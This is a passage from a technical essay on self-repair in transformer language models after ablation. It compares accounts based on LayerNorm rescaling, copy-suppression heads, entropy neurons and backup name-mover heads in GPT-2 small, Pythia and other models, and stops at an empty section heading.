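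If the rest of the stream partly points the same way as the head's output, so that the cosine between the output and the whole stream is 0.25, zero ablation shortens the stream to 98.0, a ratio of 1.021. Substituting an unrelated output shortens it to 98.5, a ratio of 1.015. The more the other components' outputs align with the head's, the more the stream shrinks when the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda give this as their likely explanation, and expect the effect to be larger on tokens where the head's direct effect is high.

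Parallel support cannot restore a lost contribution in a plain sum, but it plays a role in self-repair because it determines how much the normalisation amplifies what remains.

Rushing and Nanda chose a head in Pythia-160M that shows the effect well and compared the LayerNorm divisor before and after ablation on the head's top 2 percent of tokens. The divisor shrank on 90.66 percent of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. This order is expected, since resampling adds a new vector of realistic size to the residual stream and zeroing adds nothing. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer, often raised the correct logit even though the head had supported the correct token.

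These examples are hand-picked, and the effect varies. Zero-ablating a head in the last layer can reduce the norm of the residual stream by around 5 percent, but for one head in GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the normalisation divisor by similar amounts. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed while ablating.

### Thirty percent or 4.5 percent

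Rushing and Nanda call their figure of around 30 percent for the normalisation directional, partly because each token's percentage is capped. They point out that rescaling often restores more than the head contributed, so an average of 30 percent could partly mean that the normalisation fully replaces the head on about 30 percent of tokens and does little on the rest.

The paper describes the 30 percent in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in others as a share of the self-repair. These shares can differ a lot. If a head contributes 1.0 and later changes restore 0.6, with 0.3 of that 0.6 coming from the normalisation, then the normalisation accounts for 30 percent of the direct effect and 50 percent of the self-repair. The method it describes measures the share of the direct effect.

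Ahmad and colleagues report a much smaller number. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 50 pairs of true and false statements for each. When they pushed the activation of one or two neurons from its value on one statement towards its value on the opposite one, certain later neurons changed their contribution to the model's verdict. To audit the normalisation, they took one such later neuron per model and calculated how much of its change could come from a longer or shorter stream. The share was at most 4.5 percent, and at most 0.6 percent when the push did not go past the opposite statement's value. In half of the cases they list, the rescaling would have changed the neuron's contribution in the opposite direction from the observed change.

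The 4.5 percent comes from a Qwen neuron that had been lowering the margin for the correct verdict by 2.86. The strongest push lengthened the stream rather than shrinking it, which reduced every direct contribution by 11 percent. That alone would have weakened the neuron's negative contribution by 0.32, out of a total change of 6.94. It also can't explain why the contribution became positive, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

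Ahmad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the type of intervention. Deleting a vector usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, whereas their swap replaces the vector with another, sometimes larger, one, which can increase the norm. They say the audit doesn't apply to deletions.

This is a good reason not to apply the 4.5 percent to ablation studies, but it can't explain the whole gap. On false statements in Gemma, the swap shortened the stream enough to amplify everything by 8 percent, four times the amplification in the worked example above. That rescaling could have changed the audited neuron's contribution by only about 0.06, and in the wrong direction, while the observed change was 1.33.

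The larger difference is what the rescaling acts on. Rushing and Nanda measure the whole logit, which may be 15, so a 2 percent increase adds about 0.3. Ahmad and colleagues measure one neuron's contribution. The audited neuron in Gemma contributes −1.42 on true statements in the undisturbed model, so a 2 percent increase in scale changes its contribution by only 0.03, compared with an observed change of 1.89. Normalisation can therefore account for much of the change in a logit after a deletion, but almost none of the change in a particular neuron's contribution after a swap.

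Each result is probably correct for the quantity it measures. Rushing and Nanda's is more relevant to self-repair in an ablation study, but it is rough and comes from old models. The careful audit of newer models measures a different quantity.

The normalisation can't account for everything in the ablation studies either. The 70 percent that McGrath and colleagues measured in Chinchilla excludes its effect, so later layers must have been writing something different. Some of that difference might be passive, because a transformer usually normalises the stream before each layer reads it as well as at the end. Gong and colleagues found that the known backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance when the normalisation was frozen.

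Results from Edin and colleagues suggest that, among the passive steps, normalisation matters more than the softmax, at least when tracing a prediction back to the input. Their method corrects for both. On yes-or-no questions in Llama-3.2 1B, they scored how much the prediction weakened when they removed the tokens the method ranked highest. The score was 0.69 with both corrections, 0.68 without the softmax correction and 0.36 without the normalisation correction. Most of their comparisons showed the same pattern. In Qwen-2.5 3B, however, dropping the normalisation correction usually improved this score, though it often worsened a companion score.

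### Residual networks as ensembles

The parallel-support explanation predates this work. Residual networks are image-recognition networks whose layers add to a running sum, as a transformer's layers do. In 2016, Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie argued that these networks behave like ensembles of many shallower networks. They found that deleting a single layer from a trained residual network barely changed its accuracy, while deleting one from a conventional network without the running sum ruined its accuracy. They reasoned that a signal can either pass through each layer or skip it, so a network with $n$ layers contains $2^n$ paths, and deleting one layer leaves half of them intact.

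The surviving paths explain why the network still works, but they don't produce self-repair by surviving. Consider a network with an input $x$ and two layers, where the first adds $a_1$ times what it reads and the second adds $a_2$ times what it reads. The output is the sum of four paths:

$$y = x + a_1 x + a_2 x + a_1 a_2 x$$

The first layer's direct effect is $a_1 x$. Deleting the layer removes both that path and the path through both layers, so the output falls by $a_1 x + a_1 a_2 x$. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, the self-repair is $-a_1 a_2 x$. The path that skips the first layer and passes through the second, $a_2 x$, does not contribute to the self-repair.

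Let $x$ be 10 and $a_1$ be 0.5, so that the first layer adds 5. If $a_2$ is 0.4, deleting the first layer lowers the output from 21 to 14. The drop of 7 is larger than the layer's direct effect of 5, so this is breakage. If $a_2$ is −0.4, the deletion lowers the output from 9 to 6. The drop is only 3, so the second layer has compensated for 2 of the 5. Nothing in this network saturates or rescales, and the second layer follows the same rule with or without the first. It compensates because it was cancelling part of what the first layer added.

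## Components that suppress a signal and relax when it is removed

The second layer of that small network wrote −0.4 times its input, so it cancelled less when its input was smaller. Rushing and Nanda call this kind of cancelling "erasure" and the self-repair that appears when it stops "anti-erasure". In their example, an early component P adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component N, which depends on P's output, adds $-0.7x$. Ablating P removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

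With $x = 2$, the contributions are:

| | P | N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| P ablated, N held at its clean output | 0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| P ablated, N free to respond | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P's direct effect is 2.0, and ablating P lowers the logit by 2.0 if N cannot respond. If N can respond, the logit falls by 0.6, and the formula gives a self-repair of 1.4. But no component has replaced the lost signal. N had been cancelling 1.4 of the 2.0 that P wrote, so P was raising the logit by only 0.6 on balance. One could equally say that the direct effect overstated P's contribution by 1.4.

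Anti-erasure can restore only what the erasing component was removing. Ablating P therefore lowers the logit unless N had been cancelling more than P wrote. If P wrote $x$ and N wrote $-1.2x$, ablating P would raise the logit by $0.2x$.

Rushing and Nanda count this as erasure only if N responds to P. Suppose instead that a third, earlier component causes P to write 2.0 and N to write −1.4. The clean run looks the same, but ablating P leaves N at −1.4, so the logit falls by the full 2.0 and there is no self-repair.

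An erasing component responds to the presence of a signal and writes nothing when there is nothing to cancel, so it needs no information about what the signal should have been. It is harder to explain why training would produce such a component, since it uses capacity to cancel the output of earlier ones.

### Late MLP layers and the top token

Some late MLP layers in Chinchilla partly erased the signal for the top token. They lowered its logit, but lowered it less after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues describe this as negative feedback.

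The choice of token makes the finding more convincing. The top-ranked token is more likely to be one that the MLP layers raised, which should have pushed their measured contributions upwards, yet many late layers still lowered it.

Tracking one token doesn't show what the layers do to the others. An MLP layer might lower the logit for "baseball" specifically because attention has promoted it, or it might pull every logit towards the average. If the top three logits are 10, 6 and 5 above the average, shrinking those distances by a tenth lowers the logits by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. In both cases, a researcher who tracks only "baseball" would see the layer lower its logit, and lower it less once attention stops promoting it. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the erasing components have a "recalibration" effect over a wider range of tokens.

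The negative contributions were already present in the clean run, which fits the redundancy explanation that compensation comes from existing connections. Measurements of whole layers are too coarse to show what those connections are for.

### A head that lowers words the model is about to copy

The best-understood erasing component is a single attention head in GPT-2 small, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero). Wang and colleagues found that it lowers the logit of the correct name on the indirect object task, which seemed counterproductive. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained this as one instance of the head's general behavior on ordinary text.

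For example, given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because words that have appeared in a text tend to reappear. At the position of "and", head L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which leaves more probability for "war".

A head's weights determine where it attends and what it writes as a result, and McDougall and colleagues tested the two separately. To test attention, they gave the head an input equal to one token's unembedding vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's logit. This imitates a stream in which the model is already predicting that token. For 95.72 percent of the vocabulary, the head attended to the predicted token more than to any other token. To test the output, they calculated what the head writes when it attends to a given token. For 84.70 percent of tokens, the token's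 own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of about 50,000. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

To test how much of the head's behaviour this rule covers, McDougall and colleagues kept the head's output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the model's predictions of those same tokens. The reduced head preserved 76.9 percent of the original's effect, measured by how far the output probabilities moved compared with mean-ablating the head. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the same filters preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads. Measured by the absolute change in the model's loss (its penalty for giving the true next token a low probability), the reduced head recovered only 45 percent of the effect.

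On the indirect object task, the name mover heads in layer 9 write "Mary" into the residual stream. L10H7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, even though "Mary" is the correct answer, because the head suppresses copied words whether they are right or wrong.

### What happens when the copying stops

Ablating the name movers removes the prediction that L10H7 responds to. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, with its value on prompts containing unrelated names. The difference between each head's attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. Almost all of the heads' tendency to suppress "Mary" rather than "John" had therefore come from the name movers.

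They then ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the margin between the two names changed. L10H7 and L11H10 supplied 39 percent of the total change by lowering "Mary" less than before. This is a share of the later components' combined response, not of the name movers' lost contribution. Much of the rest came from heads that take over the copying.

The signal these heads respond to is still partly unknown. The obvious candidate is the unembedding direction for "Mary", since a stream that points that way predicts "Mary". McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into parts parallel and perpendicular to that direction, and found that the perpendicular part mattered slightly more to L10H7's attention. On general text, attention scores rebuilt from the unembedding direction alone recovered only 25 percent of the head's effect. This rose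 to 61 percent when they also counted related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitted a scale and an offset for every token. The rest of the signal may be some other mark that copying heads leave behind, but its presence would still be what switches the suppression on.

Copy suppression also compensates for its own removal. L10H7 weakens the stream's prediction of a copied word, which leaves L11H10 less to suppress. Ablating L10H7 makes that prediction stronger, so L11H10 lowers the word's logit more. This is better evidence for the error-correction reading than the 39 percent, because L11H10 responds to an excess by removing some of it.

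### Single neurons that relax

Rushing and Nanda searched the MLP layers for the neurons responsible for erasure. They began with L10H11, a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They resample-ablated it, kept the 2 percent of tokens on which the final MLP layer compensated most, and identified for each token the neuron that contributed most to the compensation.

A neuron's vector is fixed, so after an ablation the neuron can help the correct token by activating more if its vector favours the token, or less if its vector opposes it. On most of the selected tokens, the top neuron opposed the correct token in the clean run and opposed it less after the ablation. The final MLP layer as a whole usually supported the correct token strongly on these tokens. A layer can therefore contain neurons that erase even if its total contribution is positive, and McGrath and colleagues' layer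 totals would not reveal them.

Rushing and Nanda tested how concentrated the effect is by ablating one late head in each of four models and ranking the neurons in the final MLP layer by how much each compensated. They used the 2 percent of tokens on which the head's direct effect was highest. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in that layer, the top neuron compensated for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect on more than 40 percent of these tokens. The first few neurons could often account for most of the layer's compensation, though Rushing and Nanda report this anecdotally and give no summary figure.

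The ranking makes compensation look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda ranked the neurons separately for each token, after seeing how each one changed. Thousands of other neurons also change slightly, some adding to the logit and others subtracting from it. If the top five neurons add 0.5 to the logit, others add 0.4 and the rest subtract 0.5, the layer's net compensation is 0.4, and the top five appear to supply 125 percent of it. Rushing and Nanda note that the top neurons' sum can exceed the layer's total.

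Not all of the leading neurons are erasers. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, the top-ranked neurons typically opposed the correct token in the clean run, but in Llama-7B, the largest of the four models, only the first-ranked neuron did.

Different neurons compensate on different prompts. When Rushing and Nanda ablated L10H11 and listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, no neuron appeared in more than 16 percent of the lists. They suggest a link to suppression neurons, which lower the probabilities of a group of related words. If one neuron suppresses the names of sports and another suppresses the names of cities, the neuron that relaxes depends on which word the ablated head was promoting. This variation is evidence against the idea that training built a substitute for L10H11, since a substitute should respond whenever that head is missing. It is consistent with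 many neurons each suppressing their own group of words, whichever head promotes them.

### Why a network would suppress its own predictions

A language model is trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true next token, so extra confidence brings diminishing returns. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and the model raises the probability of its favourite from 0.98 to 0.99. If the favourite is right, the loss falls by about 0.01. If it is wrong, the true token's probability halves and the loss rises by about 0.69. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the favourite is right more than about 98.5 percent of the time.

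McDougall and colleagues suggest that heads like L10H7 may form to prevent this kind of overconfidence. They calculated how each head's direct contribution changes the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over candidates. Most heads lower the entropy, but L10H7 raises it more than any other head. It also reduces their measure of overconfidence, while most heads increase it. (One sentence in their discussion claims that removing L10H7 makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this measurement.)

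L10H7's effects also fit hedging, in which the head would usually make the prediction slightly worse and occasionally prevent a confident mistake. The head worsens the prediction on almost as many tokens as it improves, and about half of its benefit comes from the 5 percent of completions where it has the most effect. McDougall and colleagues sampled from those completions and found that 80 percent were cases of copy suppression.

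Other components appear to control the model's confidence without suppressing any particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes entropy neurons, found in the last MLP layer of GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B. These neurons write large vectors in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, so they barely change any logit directly. But the vectors increase the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales down every logit. This makes the model less confident and hardly changes its ranking of the candidate words.

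In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues capped one of these neurons at its average activation and compared the model's loss on each token with and without the cap. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. They also fed the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, induction heads can copy what came next the first time, and the model's confidence rises sharply. Capping the neuron during the repeat reduced the output's entropy by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been holding that confidence down. When they switched off three induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level during the first copy of the sequence.

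This resembles anti-erasure. A head that makes the model confident activates a neuron that lowers its confidence, and the neuron becomes less active when the head is ablated. The effect on the logits could be large enough to matter. Suppose the residual stream has length 100, and the neuron contributes a vector of length 20 at right angles to the rest of the stream. If an ablation halves that vector, the stream shortens to about 98.5. The normalisation then scales every logit up by about 1.5 percent, which adds 0.23 to a logit of 15.

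Because an entropy neuron has almost no direct effect, Rushing and Nanda's accounting would attribute that gain to the normalisation. Some of their 30 percent could therefore come from learned confidence control and not from arithmetic alone. Entropy neurons can't explain the normalisation effect that Rushing and Nanda found for heads in the last layer of Pythia, because no neuron comes after those heads. Neither group measured entropy neurons' share of the 30 percent.

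### Evidence since 2025

*Copy Suppression* and the work on entropy neurons mostly studied small, older models. Later work has confirmed the effect on confidence but complicated the explanation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium one after another changed output entropy far more than loss. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered answer entropy on a question-answering dataset, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tested several open models on multiple-choice questions and found a "confidence correction phase" in the upper layers, where the model's confidence changes after the answer is determined.

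But entropy neurons probably do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tested models on prompts that conflict with what they learned in training. Removing the entropy neurons shifted some answers towards the information in the prompt, by 2 percent in Pythia-1.4B and 6.2 percent in Llama-3-8B. Dividing every logit by the same number cannot change which token ranks first, so rescaling alone is unlikely to explain this. The neurons also seem to limit copying, which makes them more like L10H7.

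*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions trained further to become assistants. The two versions differ in confidence but have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so these neurons cannot account for the difference.

McDougall and colleagues warn that the effect on calibration may be incidental. In their alternative account, early heads learn to copy words naively, and suppression forms later to limit the errors this causes. They proposed testing this by checking whether suppression appears along with copying in models partway through training.

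In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran a similar test on the indirect object task in Pythia models. Early in training, the models temporarily prefer the repeated name, "John", to the correct "Mary". At its worst point, Pythia-160M preferred the correct name on only 31.7 percent of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that were already copying the repeated name, and showed that neutralising them improved the model's preference. They also tracked the head that would eventually do most to favour the correct name, by making "John" less likely. This head gave the second "John" less than 1 percent of its attention at the worst point and 85 percent a thousand training steps later.

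They then put the head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The average margin of the correct name over the repeated one rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35 percent of the way to its final value. In Pythia-410M, the same transplant moved the margin 68 percent of the way.

This order of events supports the naive-copying account, but Dahiya and Blondin don't claim to know why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the model may happen to learn copying sooner from its training data. It's also unclear whether the head they studied is an eraser in Rushing and Nanda's sense. It might respond to the repetition of "John" in the text rather than to the copying heads' output, and would then keep lowering "John" after a researcher removed those heads.

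The naive-copying and calibration accounts are largely compatible. A model that copies too readily is overconfident about words it has already seen, so suppressing those words improves its calibration. The accounts differ on which problem led the head to form during training, and we can't determine that from the finished model.

### Whether controlling overconfidence is error correction

Proponents of the error-correction reading have a good reply to these objections. L10H7 reads a provisional prediction and lowers it if the predicted word is a copied one. Training produced this behaviour, which depends on the signal and improves the model's predictions on average, so it seems to meet every requirement for a learned error-correction mechanism. Joshi and colleagues call a similar process "correction", and the error-correction reading covers wrong signals as well as missing ones.

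I think this reply succeeds for ordinary runs, with the qualification that L10H7 corrects a bias the model has on average and doesn't check whether a particular prediction is wrong. It lowers "love" after "All's fair in love and", but it also lowers "Mary" when "Mary" is the correct answer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines heads, including L10H7, that help GPT-2 prefer a true statement to a false one in the prompt. Its results suggest that these heads have only a limited ability to single out false statements, and so may be suppressing copying in general.

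That reply doesn't apply to the ablated run, though. Removing the name movers leaves the model with too little support for "Mary". An error-correcting component would have to add support, but L10H7 only subtracts less. It discounts a copied word roughly in proportion to how strongly the model predicts it, so a weaker prediction gets a smaller discount. This rule would be equally good for calibration if heads were never ablated.

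A suppressing component that did more than relax would be evidence for actual repair. A pure eraser contributes nothing once the signal is gone, so a component that lowered "Mary" in the clean run and raised it after the ablation would need another explanation. Ahmad and colleagues audited a neuron in Qwen that did switch from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, but only after they had pushed the upstream signal past its opposite value. An eraser that multiplies its input by −0.7 would also change sign if its input did, so the switch alone doesn't show that the neuron did anything except cancel.

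## Backup heads that take over a removed head's task

When the name movers are removed, copy-suppression heads can only suppress the correct answer, "Mary", less strongly, but other heads in GPT-2 small start adding support for it. Wang and colleagues found eight such heads and called them backup name movers. They are the strongest case for the error-correction reading because they supply the missing answer themselves.

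### The name movers and the eight backups

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object task to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Later heads, called S-inhibition heads, carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". The three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, then copy "Mary".

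The backup heads are in layers 9 to 11 and receive the same information as the name movers, which gives them the separate route to the answer that any replacement needs. Ablating the name movers leaves both names in the text and the S-inhibition heads working, so a later head can still attend to the right name.

Gong and colleagues measured what each group of heads adds directly to the margin between the two names, before and after zero-ablating the name movers:

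| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin, including contributions from outside the heads | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backup heads compensate for 1.11 of the 2.52 in lost direct support. The other 133 heads, including the two copy-suppression heads, compensate for slightly more, 1.17. So backup heads provide a little under half of the compensation that comes from heads, even in the circuit where researchers first found them.

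Two of the eight documented backups, L9H0 and L9H7, can't have responded to the ablation. They are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, and heads in one layer all read the residual stream before any of them adds to it. Their outputs are therefore the same before and after the ablation. Their measured contribution can still grow a little through the final normalisation, and losing them may matter more when fewer other heads are copying the name, but they don't take over the removed heads' task. Only the other six could have changed their behaviour.

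### What changes in a backup head

Gong and colleagues use L10H6 as their example. In the intact model, it gives "Mary" 29 percent of its attention from the end of the sentence, as expected of a name mover, but adds only 0.07 to the margin. With the name movers removed, it adds 0.21. On average, the eight backups already attend to the right name before ablation, with attention of 0.19 compared with 0.03 for other heads.

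McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to explain why the backup heads' contribution grows. For a given name, they took the vector that a name mover writes when it copies that name, and calculated how this vector changes the attention score that each later head gives the name. The vector lowers the score for backup heads and raises it for copy-suppression heads. When the name movers copy "Mary", the backups therefore attend to "Mary" less than they otherwise would. Ablating the name movers removes this inhibition, so the backups attend to "Mary" more. Because they copy whatever name they attend to, they also add more support for it.

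Suppose a backup head would give "Mary" an attention score of 4 without inhibition, the name movers' output lowers that score by 2, and fourteen other tokens each have a score of 0. "Mary" gets 35 percent of the head's attention in the ordinary run and 80 percent after the name movers are ablated. The head computes attention the same way both times, but the ablation removes the −2 from the score for "Mary".

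Ahmad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They estimated how strongly each of ten later heads responds to the name movers L9H6 and L9H9, then measured how closely each head's query, key and value weights align with the name movers' outputs. Alignment with the query weights, which help determine where a head attends, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the strength of the response. For the key and value weights, the correlation was about −0.25, which is not distinguishable from zero with only ten heads. So the name movers seem to affect where later heads attend rather than what they copy.

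It's less clear what the query depends on. One candidate, as for L10H7, is the unembedding direction for "Mary". McDougall and colleagues tested this by changing the name movers' output and passing on to the later heads' queries either the part of the change along the unembedding direction or the part perpendicular to it, with the normalisation frozen. For most backup heads, leaving out the unembedding direction made little difference. The signal that suppresses these heads is mostly in the rest of the name movers' output, and no one has identified it.

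This fits poorly with the error-correction reading. A component that checked whether the answer had enough support would have to measure how strongly the stream favours "Mary", but the backups appear to detect some other trace that copying heads leave behind. If a different component had raised "Mary" by the same amount without leaving that trace, the backups would presumably have copied "Mary" anyway and raised it too far. The inhibition also doesn't depend on whether the copied name is correct. If a name mover copied "John" by mistake, the backups would attend less to "John", which would look like correction, but they also attend less to "Mary" when "Mary" is right.

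### Scoring a head by how much its importance grows

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads with a method they call conditional co-ablation. It ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set of primary heads already removed. Write $z_0$ for the intact model's logits and $z_M$ for the logits after ablating a set of heads $M$. For a candidate $u$ and a set $P$ of primary heads, the two effects are

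$$d_{\text{intact}} = z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \qquad\qquad d_{\text{removed}} = z_P - z_{P\cup\{u\}}$$

and the score is the growth in their size:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(d_{\text{removed}}) - \mathcal{E}(d_{\text{intact}})$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. It is a variance, so shifting every logit by the same amount counts as no effect.

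Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. If ablating a head lowers only the logit for "Mary", by 0.5, then $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.0225. If ablating the same head lowers that logit by 1.5 when the name movers are removed, $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.2025, and the head's score is 0.18. Even an important head scores zero if ablating it lowers the logit by 1.5 in both conditions.

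Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked how well the ranking picked out the eight documented backups. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking by | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
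| Ablation effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |
| Growth, with normalisation frozen | 0.983 |

The 0.941 slightly overstates how well the ranking picks out backups. Only eight of the 141 heads are backups, so a ranking can score well while placing quite a few other heads near the top, and only four of the top eight are documented backups. The test may also be partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by how they changed when the name movers were removed. To address this, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set from the intact model alone. It contains heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little. Three of its five heads are documented backups, and the growth score recovers the set at 0.983.

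For the most informative control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and shift in the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the ranking recovered the backups at only 0.40, worse than guessing. Rushing and Nanda had warned that an ablation can put a model in a state that no input could produce, where it may behave erratically. The control makes that an unlikely explanation here, because removing these sets disturbs the model about as much as removing the name movers. It also shows that the backups, at least in these heads, respond to the loss of the name movers in particular and not to damage in general.

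After the name movers are removed, holding the documented backups at their intact outputs lowers the margin by 0.57. Gong and colleagues ran the same test on other groups of heads. Holding the eight heads with the highest growth scores lowered the margin by 0.90, and holding eight heads chosen by a gradient method, none of them documented backups, lowered it by 1.36. Gong and colleagues point out that a large drop doesn't prove that a group is the backup circuit. But these larger drops suggest that the eight documented backups are not the only heads whose response keeps the margin up.

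### Why an intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup head and an irrelevant head can look identical in the intact model, which explains the poor scores in the first two rows of the table.

Their proof builds an example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are removed. A backup head $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$ both have activation 1, which ablation sets to 0. The logits are

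$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right] w$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation and $w$ is the direction that favours the answer. The irrelevant head's activation doesn't appear.

With the primary heads present, $q$ is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating either $b$ or $n$ changes nothing, and the gradient of the output is zero for both. Any score that uses only a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model must therefore give the two heads the same value. After the primary heads are removed, the bracket equals $a_b$, so $b$ supplies all of $w$. Ablating $b$ then removes the support for the answer, while ablating $n$ still changes nothing.

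The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it does happen in GPT-2. It also doesn't favor either learned error correction or passive redundancy. In the formula, $b$ always has activation 1, so it doesn't switch on when the primary heads are removed. The output just doesn't depend on $b$ while they are present. Replacing the bracket with ordinary saturation, $\min(q + a_b, 1)$, gives the same activations, gradients and ablation effects in every condition the proof uses.

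Real backup heads are easier to find than the one in the proof. Gong and colleagues measured how closely the size of each head's output correlates with that of the name movers across prompts in the intact model. Ranking heads by this correlation recovers the documented backups with a score of 0.93, almost as well as the growth score, and ranking them by attention to the correct name gives 0.96. The proof doesn't cover either measure, since the first compares heads with each other and the second uses knowledge of the task. Their success means that the backups are active on the same prompts as the name movers and attend to the same word, which fits a group of heads with one job better than reserve heads that become active only after a failure.

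The growth score predicts repair much less well outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues ran twelve tests with other prompt forms and other primary sets, including induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. They compared each head's score with the repair it carried, which they measured by removing the primary set and holding that head's output at its value in the intact model. The average rank correlation was +0.123, with a 95 percent interval from 0.047 to 0.201. The correlation was positive in eleven of the twelve tests, so there is probably some relationship, but it was only about 0.20 even for the name movers and 0.03 for heads that detect duplicate tokens. Most heads carry almost no repair, and noise in their relative ranks may lower the correlation. Even so, a researcher couldn't use the score to predict how much a given head will compensate.

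The method did better at choosing sets of heads. In eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, removing its ten highest-scoring heads along with the main induction heads did more damage than removing ten random heads along with them. It did more damage than removing the ten next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight models.

### An undone task or a shared job

Rushing and Nanda suggest why a later head might take over an ablated head's task. In their account, an early component writes a signal to the residual stream that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. Several later heads can do it. The earliest one that reads the signal does the task and probably writes a second signal that the task is complete. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal remains in the residual stream without the second, so the next capable head does the task.

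There are three pieces of evidence, the first two reported without figures. The first is that the backup heads sometimes copied names in the intact model when GPT-2 small ran on more general text. So these heads already copy names, but they do little of it on the indirect object task.

They also gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began moving names. This amounts to zero-ablating every attention head and MLP layer between the two groups, so it doesn't isolate what had kept the backups from moving names. It does show that the same input activates both groups, which Rushing and Nanda call a shared stimulus.

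The last experiment tested a head's effect on itself by adding the head's output to the stream it reads and running the head again. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to how much of their own output had been added. The main example is L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium. A head that writes a signal meaning "done" should behave this way when it reads its own signal. Other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture, so this reduction isn't a general property of attention heads.

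The account also has exceptions. Rushing and Nanda report, anecdotally, that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired. They suggest that these basic operations have dedicated heads because they are always needed. Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern in their controls. Removing the name movers reduced the margin by 0.28, but removing the induction heads reduced it by 1.34 and removing the S-inhibition heads reduced it by 1.31, both about half of the original margin. This circuit has much more backup for its last step than for the steps that feed it.

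One can describe a backup head as a head that responds when a task is undone, or as one that does the same job as the name movers but holds back while they are doing it. The descriptions are similar, because holding back also requires the head to respond to whether the job has been done. They differ over which condition the head is for. If it exists to deal with an undone task, it is for cases like the ablated run and is on standby in ordinary runs. If it shares a job with the name movers, it ordinarily works on text where the earlier heads copy weakly or miss the name, and the ablated run happens to resemble such text.

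The evidence favours the shared-job account. The backups copy names in undamaged models, and they attend to "Mary" even while the name movers are working. McDougall and colleagues' calculation also fits this account, because it shows that the name movers' output lowers the backups' attention, and that removing this output only leaves the attention at the level it would otherwise have had. The undone-task account is still partly right, because a backup's output depends on whether an earlier head has copied the name, whereas in additive voting every component writes the same thing regardless. Of all the mechanisms behind self-repair, this is the closest to a component that detects a loss.

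This still does not show that training prepared the heads for ablation. Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout may have caused the behaviour is a separate claim, and a head that reduces its output to avoid copying the same name twice would behave the same way under ablation.

### Whether the backups were dormant

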